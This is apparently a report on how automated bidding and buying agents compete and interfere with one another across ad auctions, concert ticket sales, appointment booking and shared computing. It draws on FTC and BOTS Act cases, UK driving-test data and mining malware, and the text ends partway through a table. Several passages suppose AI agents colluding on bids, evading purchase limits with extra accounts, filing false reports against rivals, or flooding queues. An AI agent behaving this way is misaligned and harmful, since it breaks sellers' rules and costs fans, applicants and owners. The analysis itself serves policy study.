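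### What a learning bidder would be rewarded for

The early bidding programs followed simple rules and did not need to plan beyond their next bid. Overture charged each advertiser its own bid before it adopted second-price auctions. *Strategic Bidder Behavior in Sponsored Search Auctions* describes scripted "autobidders" that saved their owners money under this rule. An advertiser paying $0.80 for the top place when the next bid was $0.60 could cut its bid to $0.61 and stay on top. When two such programs competed, their bids repeatedly climbed gradually and then dropped suddenly, producing a sawtooth pattern in the prices.

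A reinforcement-learning agent could look further ahead, and what it learned would depend on how far ahead it looked. In the three-bidder example, B pays $0.50 a click whether it bids $0.51 or $1.99. If A doesn't react, bidding $1.99 earns B $18 more over the day because A's ad disappears in the afternoon. An agent that scores the whole day's profit can learn this, but one that scores each click separately has no reason to prefer either bid.

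B gets feedback slowly because it can't see A's budget until it runs out, and one keyword provides only one trial a day. A firm that bids on thousands of keywords gets thousands of daily trials. But if A is also a learning agent, it will learn to reply with $1.98, and high bids will no longer look attractive to B.

An agent that scores results over several days has a better option. Suppose A and B take turns in the top place, and the one in second place bids only $0.51. The top agent then pays $0.51 a click instead of $1.50 or more. Averaged over two days, A makes $187 a day instead of $150, and B makes $112 instead of $75.

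| What B's agent does | B's daily profit |
|---|---|
| Bids $1.50 every day | $75 |
| Bids $1.99, and A does not react | $93 |
| Bids $1.99, and A replies with $1.98 | $2 or less |
| Takes turns with A at low prices | $112 |

The search engine loses here, as its daily income falls from $175 to $76. Keeping bids low together is collusion, and it pays B twice as much as draining A's budget does. It is also harder to learn, because A and B must each give up the top place every other day. This arithmetic shows what the auction would reward, but real agents may never find it. With more bidders, turn-taking is harder to arrange, and most of them gain less from draining one rival's budget, since only those ranked below that rival move up.

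How spitefully a language-model agent bids depends heavily on the wording of its instructions. "Maximise profit" corresponds to α = 0 in the formula for spiteful bidding, while "Outperform this competitor" makes α positive, so it becomes worth losing some money to hurt the rival.

### What the search engine controls

Search engines commonly refund advertisers who can show that clicks were false. A refund gives A back its $75 but not the customers it missed that afternoon, and B keeps its $37.50. Detecting false clicks before charging for them is a better remedy, because A's budget then lasts all day and B has nothing to gain. Charging advertisers for each sale instead of each click would also remove the reward for false clicks. But it would give advertisers a reason to hide sales from the search engine, and Wilbur and Zhu did not expect it to replace pay-per-click.

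Search engines can also do the bidding themselves. Sayedi, of the University of Washington, describes an optional tool that places and automatically adjusts bids on an advertiser's behalf. An advertiser's agent that uses such a tool may still set the budget, but it loses most of its ability to bid vindictively because it can't place a bid one cent below a particular rival's. The advertiser must also trust the search engine, which can earn more from one advertiser by raising another's bid, at no immediate cost to the second.

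Automatic bidding does not stop false clicks, because they come from outside the auction, and it may let an attacker use them to lower a rival's bid as well as drain its budget. Suppose A has no budget limit and its bidding software bases each bid on the share of clicks that lead to a sale. If a third of A's clicks are false, its bid falls from $2.00 to $1.33. B then gets the top place, but it pays $1.33 a click and earns less than it did in second place. If half the clicks are false, A's bid falls to $1.00, and B earns $2.50 an hour more than before. Ranking ads by popularity works against the attacker. Google's early formula multiplied each bid by the share of viewers who clicked, so any undetected false clicks would have made A's ad look more popular and helped it keep its place.

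## Ticket sales: buying faster than the limits allow

In an ad auction, competition pushes the price up until only the highest bidders are left. Concert tickets usually go on sale at a fixed price, which for a popular show can be far below what some fans would pay. Tickets to Tate McRae's August 2025 concert in Cleveland cost $50 to $75 from Ticketmaster and resold for about $120 to $200. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, gives these prices in its *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2026) against Elite Events, a ticket broker. A reseller could make roughly $100 a seat, but only by getting through the checkout before the tickets sold out.

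Sellers add rules to share out the seats. A purchase limit, often four to eight tickets, stops one buyer from taking a whole section, and an online queue lets buyers in by turn. Identity checks are supposed to ensure that each account belongs to a different person. Ticketmaster compares names, billing addresses, card numbers and internet addresses, and sometimes texts a code to the buyer's phone. The limit and the queue depend on these checks, because a person with 50 accounts can buy up to the limit 50 times and hold 50 places in the queue.

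The Better Online Ticket Sales (BOTS) Act, which the US Congress passed in 2016, forbids bypassing the security measures that enforce a ticket seller's posted purchase limits or its rules on the order of purchase. It also forbids reselling tickets bought this way if the reseller took part in the bypass or should have known about it. The maximum fine is about $53,000 each time a broker exceeds a limit, according to WSOC TV's *US government tries to crack down on alleged resale ticket schemes* (2026).

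### The Key Investment Group case

The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2025) against Key Investment Group, a Baltimore broker, has the best figures on what a broker earns this way. Between November 2022 and December 2023, the company allegedly bought at least 379,776 tickets from Ticketmaster in more than 107,265 purchases, for nearly $57 million, and resold some of them for about $64 million. The difference between these amounts is not its margin, because the $57 million includes tickets it didn't resell.

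The complaint also has figures that do match. From June 2022 to December 2023, the company bought 321,286 tickets to concerts and other non-sports events for $46,756,601, and resold them for $52,418,398. The gross margin was therefore

($52,418,398 − $46,756,601) ÷ 321,286 = $17.62 per ticket

or 12% of the average purchase price of $145.53. Wages, software and the cost of the accounts would reduce it further. The same calculation for particular concerts gives very different results.

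| Key Investment Group's purchases | Tickets | Accounts used | Gross margin per ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,261 non-sports events | 321,286 | Not given | $17.62 |
| 38 Taylor Swift concerts | 2,280 | Not given | $533.78 |
| Swift in Las Vegas, 25 March 2023 | 273 | 49 | $436.73 |
| Bruce Springsteen in New Jersey, 1 September 2023 | 1,530 | 277 | $13.66 |

The Swift tickets were less than 1% of the total but brought in about a fifth of the margin. The limit in Las Vegas was six tickets, and the 49 accounts bought an average of 5.6 each, so most of them could have passed for ordinary fans. Together they made $119,227, while one account with six tickets would have made about $2,600. At the Springsteen concert the limit was four, but accounts bought an average of 5.5, so some must have exceeded it.

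Accounts were cheap, and the company created or acquired more than 13,000 of them in just over three years. It bought hundreds from members of the public. Its flyers offered $5 for opening an account and $5 to $20 for each code to a Verified Fan presale, which Ticketmaster holds for registered fans. At the average margin, the profit on two tickets would cover the cost of an account and a code.

Key Investment Group asked the court to dismiss the case because it didn't use bots. Chief Judge George Russell refused in a *Memorandum Opinion* (US District Court for the District of Maryland, 2026). He pointed out that the Act applies to "any person" who circumvents a security measure, and that the word "bots" appears only in the acronym of its title. He wrote that bots, the people who program them, or people working together to do what bots do could all cause the harm Congress was worried about.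 Senator Marsha Blackburn, who drafted the law, told the court she had never understood it to cover only bots.

The broker also argued that Ticketmaster condoned its purchases, and an email attached to the complaint gives this some support. In February 2024, the broker admitted to Ticketmaster that it had used several accounts to buy 61 tickets to a Bad Bunny concert with a six-ticket limit, and asked to cancel the orders. A support agent replied that the purchases were within the guidelines as long as the accounts and cards were different. The broker already knew that the FTC was investigating, so it may have been hoping for that answer. Russell did not yet decide what Ticketmaster tolerated, but held that the law applies no matter how vigorously a seller enforces its own rules.

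At this stage a judge must assume the allegations are true, so the ruling does not establish what the company did. In May 2026, the FTC asked Russell to reconsider his decision to let a constitutional challenge to the case continue, according to Law360's *Federal Trade Commission v. Key Investment Group LLC et al*.

### Penalties and profits

The government brought its first three BOTS Act cases in January 2021, against Cartisim, Concert Specials and Just in Time Tickets. All three brokers settled and agreed to pay a total of $3.7 million, according to the FTC. Cartisim alone had taken in more than $3.8 million from resales, part of which covered the cost of the tickets. The US Department of Justice's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Equitable Relief* (2021) notes that Cartisim had promised New York's attorney general in 2016 to stop using bots to bypass security measures for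 events in the state.

Elite Events, which the FTC sued in July 2026, relied on hundreds of human buyers, many of them recruited in countries such as Egypt and the Philippines, whom it called "pullers". The FTC alleges that Elite bought 86,869 tickets to 2,431 events where it exceeded the limit, and made over $3.5 million in profit, or about $40 a ticket. The proposed settlement imposes a penalty of more than $10.7 million, but the company and its two owners can't afford that, so once they paid $300,000 the FTC would suspend the rest. They would owe the full amount if they lied about their finances.

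The payment is less than 9% of the profit, which would not deter even a broker who was certain to be caught. The order also permanently bans Elite and its owners from using these tactics, which may matter more to them than the money, but the ban does not apply to their competitors.

The largest case, still pending, is the Justice Department's October 2026 suit against REPS & Company of San Diego. The company allegedly spent more than $1.3 billion on 18.5 million tickets and made nearly $121 million, according to *Broker Sued for Allegedly Buying 18.5 Million Concert Tickets for Resale Purposes* (Alston, 2026). It allegedly used about 1,300 accounts to buy 7,624 tickets to a single Beyoncé concert in Kansas City and made $833,323, or about $109 a ticket, according to *Ticket Broker Used 1,300 Accounts to Make $833K Off One Beyoncé Concert* (Giacomazzo, 2026). REPS had not publicly responded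 when WSOC TV covered the case two days after the filing.

### Extra accounts, held seats and floods of requests

A broker that uses extra accounts gets more tickets than the limit allows. The fans it beats at the checkout are its competitors, and those who then pay the resale price become its counterparties. The extra accounts would get the broker extra seats even if nobody else were in the queue. The tactic is therefore closer to cheating to improve one's own result than to sabotaging a rival, although the fans still miss out on seats.

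Holding seats without buying them does more to obstruct other buyers. Cartisim used two scripted programs, Tixman and Tixdrop, to search Ticketmaster and automatically reserve every ticket that fit its criteria. Nobody else could buy those tickets until the reservation clock ran out. Meanwhile, Cartisim's owner, Simon Ebrani, looked through them and chose which to buy, so the programs acted as agents in reserving tickets but not in buying them.

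Like the power to cancel a bet on Polymarket, a free reservation is valuable because it lets the holder keep the good seats and drop the rest. A fan searching while seats were held would have seen fewer available, and might have settled for a worse one or paid a reseller. The practice is well documented, but its scale is unknown. The US Department of Justice counted 24,478 tickets that Cartisim bought, but gave no figure for seats it held and released, and named no concert where this happened. Elite's pullers may have held seats too, since new recruits had to get approval before checking out.

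A broker could also hold seats that it never intends to buy. Suppose it has 20 tickets that cost $100 each and is asking $180, while the box office still has 30 similar seats at $100. Few fans will pay $180 until those 30 are gone. If the broker's agent can keep the 30 seats in baskets for free, the concert looks sold out and the broker can make $1,600. This would be interference, because the holds would help the broker only by keeping a competing seller, the box office, from selling its seats. The Cartisim complaint does not allege such holds. A box office could discourage them by charging a deposit for each reservation or limiting how often a buyer can let one lapse.

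Flooding a ticket site with requests can stop a sale. In 2022, billions of requests from fans, bots and resellers overwhelmed Ticketmaster's website during a sale for Taylor Swift's Eras Tour, and the company cancelled the planned sale to the general public, according to Claims Journal (2025). Music Business Worldwide's *Trump targets scalpers* reproduces a statement in which Swift said that 2.4 million people had got tickets. WSOC TV quotes Joe Berchtold, the president of Ticketmaster's parent company, Live Nation, as describing "three times the amount of bot traffic than we had ever experienced". The remark fits the Swift sale, but WSOC TV doesn't name the sale. None of these figures shows how many of the requests came from bots, or whether the site would have coped with the fans alone.

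Buyers could overload the site without wanting it to fail. Suppose 1,000 buyers each send one request and the system picks one at random. A buyer who sends ten requests raises their chance from 0.1% to about 1%. If everyone does the same, each buyer's chance returns to 0.1%, but the site has to handle ten times as many requests. An agent trained only on whether it got a ticket would learn to send more requests, as would an agent competing for time on a shared server.

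Deliberately crashing the sale would make sense only for a broker that already had its tickets. The crash would keep other seats off the market for a while and support the resale price. Brokers still trying to buy would be shut out along with the fans.

### Whether bots attack other bots

None of these complaints describes one broker's bot attacking another's. In a sale with thousands of buyers, removing one rival would mostly benefit everyone else in the queue, so a broker would gain much more by spending $5 to open another account.

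The nearest thing to an act against other brokers was the non-compete agreement that Elite had new pullers sign before they started work. It presumably made it harder for rival brokers to hire people Elite had trained, though a firm might also want such a clause just to protect what it spent on training.

Bots would have more reason to attack each other if fewer were competing. Suppose a seller releases 20 spare seats overnight and only two brokers' bots are watching. If they are equally fast, each would get half the seats on average, but either could get all 20 by delaying the other for a few seconds. A tactic such as reserving every seat would then harm almost no one except the other bot.

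An agent might also use the seller's enforcement against a rival. Ticketmaster can cancel orders that break its limits, so an agent that recognised a competitor's accounts could report them and try to buy any seats that went back on sale. Accurate reports would help the seller and might help fans, but an agent would have no incentive to avoid sabotaging rivals with false reports unless the seller penalised them.

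Better identity checks could make such attacks more attractive. A broker can now easily improve its chances by adding accounts. If each broker could operate only a few, the easiest way to get more seats might be to make a rival lose some. Sellers would still be better off with the checks, because a broker with few accounts can do less damage, but they would need to watch for brokers attacking each other.

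### When the seller also earns from resale

Ticketmaster sells new tickets and also runs a resale site, and it charges fees on both. Suppose the fee is 20% each time. A $100 ticket that goes straight to a fan earns the company $20. If a broker buys it and resells it on the same site for $200, the company earns $20 and then another $40. Strictly enforcing the ticket limit would cost the company that $40, unless the broker would have resold the ticket elsewhere. Brokers also take on some of the seller's risk by buying tickets that may not sell.

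The FTC and seven states have sued Ticketmaster and Live Nation, alleging that they knowingly let brokers break the limits. The FTC also accuses them of deceiving the public by claiming to impose strict limits that brokers routinely exceeded. According to Inside Privacy's *FTC sues Live Nation and Ticketmaster for deceptive pricing tactics*, an internal review found that five brokers controlled 6,345 accounts and held 246,407 concert tickets. Ticketmaster also provided software called TradeDesk that let brokers manage tickets from many accounts in one place. In 2021 Ticketmaster allegedly decided against outside identity verification because it was "too effective" and could reduce revenue.

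The Key Investment Group complaint includes a slide from the internal review dated 2018, five years before the Beyoncé concert. The slide lists REPS with 1,074 accounts and 102,968 tickets. According to the slide, filtering out the tickets of brokers that used fictitious accounts on a large scale could reduce operating income by $959,000, and an eight-ticket limit on every event would have a "serious negative economic impact". These figures suggest that Ticketmaster had weighed the cost of enforcement. A fair calculation would also include what it would have gained from happier fans and artists, which the figures don't show.

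Ticketmaster says it enforces its limits and can't be held responsible for what brokers do. In September 2026, a federal judge refused to dismiss the case, so both sides have to exchange evidence (Houghton, 2026, *Ticketmaster Must Face FTC Ticket Resale Lawsuit Judge Rules*). Live Nation responded in October that the FTC was distorting the BOTS Act to punish Ticketmaster for abuse by scalpers (Houghton, 2026, *Live Nation filing calls FTC suit "perversion" of Bots Act*). The case will continue into 2027, according to *Live Nation Legal Tracker* (Houghton, 2026).

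### What a shopping agent may do

None of these complaints involves an agent run by a language model, but the rules they cite apply to the conduct, whoever or whatever engages in it. Ticketmaster's purchase policy, in force since August 2025, forbids getting around a ticket limit by using multiple accounts, payment methods or addresses, or false information. An agent that buys two tickets through its owner's only account would comply with that provision. The seller's separate rules about automated access determine whether the agent may use the website at all.

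The law is less clear about personal agents that solve the puzzles sellers use to keep out bots. The US Department of Justice listed bypassing these puzzles among Cartisim's violations. An agent that solves one to buy two tickets has not exceeded any limit, but the seller could argue that the puzzle protected the order of the queue, which the Act also covers.

The wording of an agent's task could affect whether its owner is liable. Elite's chief operations officer told more than fifty employees and agents to "buy all we can" for a McRae concert, and to use a new account, card and email address if they had bought tickets to it before. A language-model agent told only to buy all it can might work out the rest for itself. Under US law, a civil penalty requires that the defendant knew about the violation or should have known from the circumstances. An owner who never mentioned extra accounts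 could dispute that they knew or should have known, at least the first time it happened.

Agents could also make the business cheaper. Elite's job advertisements offered pullers $400 to $600 for a week of buying 80 to 120 tickets, or about $5 a ticket. That is a large cost for a broker whose gross margin averages $17.62. If software could do the work for a few cents, many concerts that are barely worth a broker's time would become profitable.

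### Lotteries, named tickets and resale caps

These cases don't include a comparison of similar sales with and without a lottery, named tickets or a resale cap, but the brokers' figures give some idea of how each would affect the reward.

A lottery is a form of batching, which the next section examines as a remedy in appointment booking. It removes the advantage of speed but still rewards extra entries. Suppose each entry has a 10% chance of winning the right to buy six tickets, and each ticket earns the $437 margin that Key Investment Group made in Las Vegas. An extra entry is then worth about $262 (0.1 × 6 × $437), while the company's flyers offered at most $25 for an account and a code. The company paid most of that only if the code arrived, so a losing entry would cost $5. A lottery therefore needs reliable identity checks as much as a queue does.

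Named tickets are less profitable to resell. If the venue checks each name at the door and the seller controls name changes, a ticket in a fictitious name is nearly worthless to a reseller. But a fan who falls ill can't simply give the seat to a friend, so the seller has to offer a refund or an official exchange.

A resale cap has the most effect on the concerts that attract the most brokers. With a cap of 10% above the purchase price, Key Investment Group's average margin on a Swift ticket would fall from $534 to at most $33. Across all its events, the average would fall from $17.62 to at most $14.55, and probably further, since the company would still lose money on tickets it had misjudged. But fans were paying an average of $861 for those Swift tickets, so brokers would have a strong reason to sell them somewhere the cap did not apply. The cap would therefore work best together with named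 tickets.

The most direct evidence on identity checks is Ticketmaster's alleged reason for rejecting them. Ticketmaster, which had detailed records of brokers' accounts, apparently expected outside verification to stop enough of their purchases to reduce its revenue. This was only a forecast, and the public knows about it only from the FTC, but Ticketmaster had little reason to exaggerate how well the checks would work.

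## Appointment booking: free slots taken by bots

Appointments at public offices are usually free or carry a fixed fee that the office refunds after an early cancellation, so a reseller can hold many slots at little risk. A ticket broker, by contrast, pays for each seat and loses money if it doesn't sell. Offices keep appointments free to give everyone equal access, according to IPP's *Allocation of online appointments* (2021), a policy brief from a French research institute.

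To pass a slot on, the reseller has to get the customer's name onto the booking, because a consulate, unlike many concerts, expects the person named on it to be the one who turns up. The office's cancellation rules often provide a way to do this.

### How a slot changes names

*How to Avoid Black Markets for Appointments With Online Booking Systems* (Hakimov, Heller and colleagues, 2019) describes how resellers take free appointment slots and sell them. The reseller's software books a slot under an invented name as soon as it appears. When a customer pays, the reseller cancels that booking, and the software immediately rebooks the slot in the customer's name. The customer then passes the identity check at the office because the name on the booking is theirs.

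Anyone can take the slot in the moment between the cancellation and the new booking, but a person who refreshes the page every few minutes will almost never see it. Some consulates delayed the return of cancelled slots to make the rebooking harder, but Hakimov and colleagues point out that software monitoring the site still gets the slots before people do.

Another reseller's software is a bigger threat, but the model leaves it out because it has only one reseller. If a customer will pay £200 and four rival bots check the site as often as the reseller's own bot, the reseller gets its slot back one time in five and earns £40 on average. Delaying all four rivals for a second would raise that to £200. Resellers therefore have a strong incentive to attack each other's bots at this point, although none of the cases below includes such an attack.

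Germany's consulates had the problem on a large scale. Demand in Beirut rose in 2014, when many Syrian refugees applied for visas to join their families or study. Resellers charged up to $500 for appointments in Beirut, Tehran and Shanghai. Slots disappeared almost as soon as they opened, yet many booked appointments went unused, probably because resellers failed to sell some slots and didn't cancel them. The German Foreign Office delayed the re-release of cancelled slots, added new ones, hired private firms and gave out some appointments by email. Resellers were still active in 2019, when the Beirut embassy warned applicants that some agencies sold forged confirmations.

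### British driving tests

The best official figures come from Great Britain, where the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA) runs the practical driving test. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into car driving test waiting times* (2025) put the average wait at 22 weeks in September 2025, up from about five in February 2020. Learners can book up to 24 weeks ahead, and waits had reached that limit at 70% of the permanent test centres. The pandemic had left a backlog, demand had grown, and DVSA had struggled to recruit examiners.

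A weekday test costs £62, and some learners reported paying up to £500 in total, which would leave a reseller as much as £438. Raising the fee to about £86, which is what DVSA spends on each test, would still leave the reseller as much as £414.

Each booking needs the licence number of a learner who has passed the theory test, and each number can hold only one booking at a time, so invented names don't work. Resellers instead used real learners' numbers, sometimes without their knowledge. The system did not check who was making the booking. It also let driving instructors swap slots between pupils so that they could put forward whoever was most ready. A reseller with access to an instructor's account could swap a customer into a good slot without releasing it, so other bots had no chance to book it.

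Swaps rose from 39,000 in 2019 to 327,000 in 2024, or 17% of all tests. Instructors made some of these swaps using the function as intended, so not all were resales. But some learners had more than 100 swaps in their names, more than any pupil would need.

Other businesses run cancellation checkers, which hold no slots. Their software watches for openings and either alerts the learner or tries to change the booking. These businesses compete with learners who search by hand, but the service they sell is a faster search. Resellers also worsen the shortage that learners pay them to get around.

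In a government call for evidence, 31% of the 21,656 people who answered the question said they had used a reseller. DVSA's *Driving test booking service consultation* (2025) reports that 25% of learners who responded had used a third-party service or app. People chose whether to respond, so neither figure is a reliable estimate for all learners.

Requests to the booking system rose from about 10 million a day in September 2024 to 50 million a day in September 2025. The National Audit Office treats the number of requests as one indicator of bot activity. DVSA provides roughly 5,400 tests a day, so the system was handling more than 9,000 requests for each test. Bot developers overcame one important defence within a day.

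### What the new rules changed

DVSA first tightened the terms for businesses in January 2025 and closed 880 business accounts by September, leaving about 11,600. It also capped swaps at 30 per learner, then lowered the cap to 10 in July. Swaps still accounted for 16% of tests in the first nine months of the year.

The 2026 rules, set out in the official guidance *Changes to driving test booking rules in 2026*, went further. Since 31 March, learners have been able to change a booking only twice, down from six times, and a swap counts as a change. Since 12 May, it has been illegal for anyone, including an instructor, to book a test for somebody else. Since 9 June, learners have been able to move a new booking only to one of the three nearest centres, or back to the original one. DVSA has also added identity checks for swaps.

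A learner who has used both changes can still cancel and book again, with a full refund if they give ten working days' notice. Resellers can therefore still cancel and rebook as they used to, but they now break the law by doing so and have to book the freed slot before anyone else does.

DVSA's *Listening, learning, changing* (2026) compares the end of March with the end of July:

| Measure | March 2026 | July 2026 |
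|---|---|---|
| Centres showing a 24-week wait | 182 | 143 |
| Weeks until at least 10% of appointments are free | 22.1 | 20.7 |
| Appointments still available to book | 7.7% | 11.8% |
| Median wait between booking and test | 9.0 weeks | 11.1 weeks |

The first three rows show an improvement, but DVSA acknowledges that the rules were not the only cause. It had 10.9% more examiners than a year earlier and carried out 197,295 tests in July, about 15% more than in the previous July. Because no test centres stayed under the old rules, nobody can separate the effect of the rules from that of the extra tests.

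Having more examiners does not easily explain why the median wait grew. DVSA expected the wait to grow because it had closed the unofficial ways of finding earlier tests. Learners who would once have paid an app to find them a cancellation presumably kept their original dates. Other learners may have taken those earlier slots, so a longer median does not mean everyone was worse off.

By October, the headline wait for a driving test had fallen below 20 weeks, after a year in which examiners conducted about 2.16 million tests (Jervis, *Driving test wait times finally dip below 20 weeks*). DVSA's target is seven weeks.

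### Ten slots under two systems

The British rules make it harder to transfer a slot, but slots still go to whoever requests them first. Hakimov and colleagues propose also removing the advantage of speed, with a batch system that collects applications for a period, such as a day, and then draws names at random. A cancelled slot goes into the next draw. This resembles the batch auctions proposed for stock exchanges, except that a lottery rather than a price decides who gets a slot.

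Suppose there are ten free slots and twenty applicants, each willing to pay up to £100. Under first come, first served, a reseller's bot books all ten slots and offers them at £60 each. Applicants have no chance of getting a slot directly, so all twenty try to buy one. The reseller collects £600, and the ten applicants who get slots are each £40 better off.

Under the batch system, each applicant has a 50% chance in the draw, worth £50 on average. The reseller can enter customers' names, but this doesn't improve their odds. A customer who pays the reseller £60 if they get a slot gains £40 half the time, or £20 on average, and would do better by applying directly.

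The reseller could enter 980 false names in the draw and win about 9.8 of the ten slots. It couldn't sell them, because a cancelled slot goes to the winner of the next draw. Each of its customers' names would have the same 1% chance as any other name.

| | First come, first served | Batch | Batch with 980 false names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slots under false names at first | 10 | 0 | 9.8 |
| Chance when applying directly | 0% | 50% | 1% |
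| Reseller's income | £600 | £0 | £0 |
| Applicants' total gain | £400 | £1,000 | £20 |

The batch system must both fix the names on bookings and allocate slots by draw instead of speed. If the reseller could still change the names, it would enter the draw many times and sell the slots it won. If names were fixed but speed still mattered, applicants would hire the reseller in advance to book for them, much as British learner drivers hired cancellation checkers.

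The last column also suggests that a reseller could threaten to flood the draw unless somebody buys a slot, which would be interference in the strict sense. Hakimov and colleagues show that this can work in theory, but only when the price of about one slot covers the reseller's whole cost, because one sale is enough to call off the flood and each applicant would rather let someone else pay. A deposit that the office returns when the applicant turns up would remove the threat. At £1 an application, the reseller would lose £980 on the 980 false names.

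### Testing the batch system in a laboratory

Hakimov and colleagues tested both systems on 240 people in Berlin, in groups of one reseller and five applicants. Each round had four slots and three or five active applicants, who valued a slot at 50 to 100 points. The reseller could stay out or pay 150 points to enter and set a price. Applicants then chose whether to buy from the reseller or apply directly. Under first come, first served, the software let the reseller book before anyone else. Under the batch system, the reseller could submit up to ten million applications.

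With five applicants under first come, first served, theory predicted a price of 60 and average sales of 3.67 slots, for a profit of about 70 (3.67 × 60 − 150). It predicted no profit in the other three settings. The table gives averages for the last five rounds in each setting. Resellers who stayed out are counted as making zero profit. The researchers adjusted the applicants' payoffs because one in five had to miss out when all five were active.

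| Applicants | System | Resellers who entered | Reseller's profit | Applicant's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | First come, first served | 79% | 22.8 | 37 |
| 5 | Batch | 20.5% | −22.7 | 69 |
| 3 | First come, first served | 47% | About −20 | 55 |
| 3 | Batch | 7.5% | −10 | 74 |

Resellers took time to learn that the batch system was unprofitable. With five applicants, 29 of the 40 resellers entered in the first round and only 6 in the last. Many who entered tried flooding the draw, but applicants were no more likely to buy afterward. Under first come, first served, applicants were more likely to buy after the reseller had taken every slot.

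The rounds with three applicants are the clearest evidence of interference. There were four slots, so a reseller could sell three at most. Yet under first come, first served, resellers who entered booked all four in 87% of cases. The fourth booking could not bring in another sale, so its purpose was to keep applicants from getting a free slot and make them pay for one of the other three. Between 15% and 20% of the slots that applicants could have used went unfilled.

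Profits fell short of the prediction partly because applicants refused to buy about a quarter of the time when the price was below what the slot was worth to them. Hakimov and colleagues suggest that some were trying to discourage the reseller. A booking agent told only to get its owner the best deal today would buy in those cases, so replacing applicants with agents could make reselling more profitable.

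One advantage of first come, first served was that when five people wanted four slots, resale tended to give them to the applicants who valued them most. This argument is weaker outside the laboratory, where paying £500 for a driving test also depends on being able to afford it. Every group used first come, first served before the batch system, so the study is better evidence about switching systems than about starting with a lottery.

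### Restaurant tables

A restaurant reservation is usually free and has a name on it, but few restaurants ask for identification. A reseller can therefore tell the customer which name to give at the door, and doesn't have to cancel the booking and try to rebook it in the customer's name before someone else takes it. A lottery would also be easy to flood, because a bot could enter under many names.

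New York State has targeted resale instead. The BOTS Act covers event tickets, so the state passed the Restaurant Reservation Anti-Piracy Act, which took effect in February 2025. It prohibits third-party services from listing or selling reservations without a written agreement with the restaurant. The law makes it harder to advertise reservations openly, but private sales are difficult to detect. If restaurants took a deposit and deducted it from the bill, resellers would lose money on unsold tables and most diners would pay nothing extra, though the deposit would penalise those who cancel for good reasons.

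### When every applicant has an agent

Britain already shows some effects of a rush for driving test slots, even without personal agents. Learners book before they have started lessons, expecting to be ready by the test date. They also book wherever they can find a slot and hope to move it later. In September 2025, learners with tests booked in Inverness lived an average of 133 kilometres away, compared with 13 kilometres for West Wickham in London. Some were students living near the test centre, but others were blocking slots that local learners could have used. In Ireland, a minister has blamed third-party booking apps for a backlog (Clarke, 2026, *Minister warns booking driving tests through third-party apps is creating a backlog*).

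If every learner had an agent, the constant searching would add traffic but no test slots, just as extra requests in a ticket sale add no tickets. Agents would also make early booking effortless. DVSA estimated in October 2025 that 680,000 people had passed the theory test but had no booking, roughly as many as were already in the system. DVSA expected only half of the 680,000 ever to book. Agents told to get their owners a licence quickly might book for all of them on the day they passed the theory test, since cancelling early is free.

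AI agents could reduce or increase no-shows. Learners failed to turn up for 52,054 tests in 2024–25, about 3% of those booked. An agent that tracks the refund deadline would release many unwanted slots in time for someone else to use them. After the deadline, its owner gains nothing from cancelling, so an agent designed only to minimise the owner's costs might not cancel. A small refund for late cancellations would give it a reason to do so.

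British law does not yet account for this kind of help. The guidance requires learners to confirm that they are the person taking the test, and allows a friend to help only while the learner is present. It does not mention software that a learner runs for herself.

With a daily lottery, agents would submit one application per person per day instead of searching for slots. But they would enter people who were not ready, and every extra entry would lower the odds for those who were. Hakimov and colleagues suggest giving more chances to applicants who have waited longer, which would help people who keep losing but would also reward joining early. They give the example of Stockholm, where the waiting list for rented flats has reached 20 years and parents sign up their newborn children.

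## Computing power: shared servers and GPU supply

Unlike a driving test slot, which can go to only one learner, a computer can run many programs at once. They slow each other down, so a program can gain by making the others stop or do less. How far it can do this depends on who controls the computer. Nobody enforces any rules on a server that criminals have broken into, while on a lawfully shared server the owner's software divides up the processors and memory. A company that wants machines to itself has to compete with others to rent or buy them.

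### Mining malware that removes its rivals

Cryptocurrency mining earns coins for large amounts of calculation. Criminals install mining malware, which is a scripted agent, on other people's servers. They keep the coins while the servers' owners pay for the computing.

Poorly protected servers attract several groups at once. The security company Intezer identified one of them, the Pacha Group, whose malware was disabling other miners on the servers it infected. Intezer's *War on the Cloud* (2019) reports strong evidence that the Pacha Group's main target was a group called Rocke. Rocke's campaigns had also been trying to shut down competing miners since April 2018, according to *Hacking groups compete for cryptojacking cloud-based infrastructure* (2019) by CERT-EU, the EU institutions' cybersecurity team.

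By 2020, mining malware commonly searched for rival miners and removed them. According to Trend Micro's *War of Linux Cryptocurrency Miners*, this was one of the first things the samples did after infecting a machine. Trend Micro's *Probing the Activities of Cloud-Based Cryptocurrency-Mining Groups* charts a typical day in 2021 on which two groups, Kinsing and 8220, repeatedly took control of the same cloud server from each other.

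If two miners split a processor equally, removing one immediately doubles the other's income. The remaining miner gets the whole benefit because only the programs on that server are competing, whereas removing a buyer from a ticket queue would also help the other buyers. Removal is automatic, so repeating it on the next server takes almost no extra effort. It also hardly changes the expected penalty, since the group already committed a crime by breaking in and the rival whose miner it removes is unlikely to call the police.

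The gain may not last, because if the groups keep removing each other, each ends up with the server about half the time, which is no better than sharing it. But neither can safely stop, because a group that did would get nothing. Trend Micro describes the contest as a major reason the groups keep improving their tools, although some groups avoid it by focusing on different parts of a system.

The earnings can be small. Three digital wallets that Trend Micro traced from its samples had taken in about $777 by September 2020, though the same criminals may have had others. When the company put a miner on one of its own systems, processor use rose from 13% to 100% and the estimated monthly electricity cost rose from $20 to $130. At that rate, one infected server would add more than $777 to its owner's electricity bill in just over seven months. The owner pays this whichever group is winning, and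 the fight itself does the owner little further harm unless the malware also shuts down the owner's programs to free up the processor, as some of it can.

### Slowing a neighbour on a shared server

Cloud companies rent out virtual machines, which behave like separate computers although several customers' machines may run on one physical server. The company's software limits each customer's processor time, but it may not control everything the customers share, such as the cache, a small, fast memory close to the processor. A running program can push another program's data out of the cache, and the other program then has to fetch that data again from slower memory.

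*Resource-Freeing Attacks* (Varadarajan, Kooburat and colleagues, 2012) showed that a customer can get more of a shared resource by giving a neighbour's machine more work. In the paper's simplest example, two websites shared a network connection. When one received requests that kept its processor fully busy, it sent out fewer pages, and the other's share of the network rose from 50% to 85%.

In their main experiment, a program that depended heavily on the cache shared a server with a busy website, whose constant interruptions made the program take up to about four and a half times as long. The researchers then sent the website enough extra work to use up its processor allowance, so it interrupted the program less often and served fewer visitors.

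| Where the program ran | Improvement from the attack |
|---|---|
| Laboratory, both machines confined to one processor core | Up to 212% |
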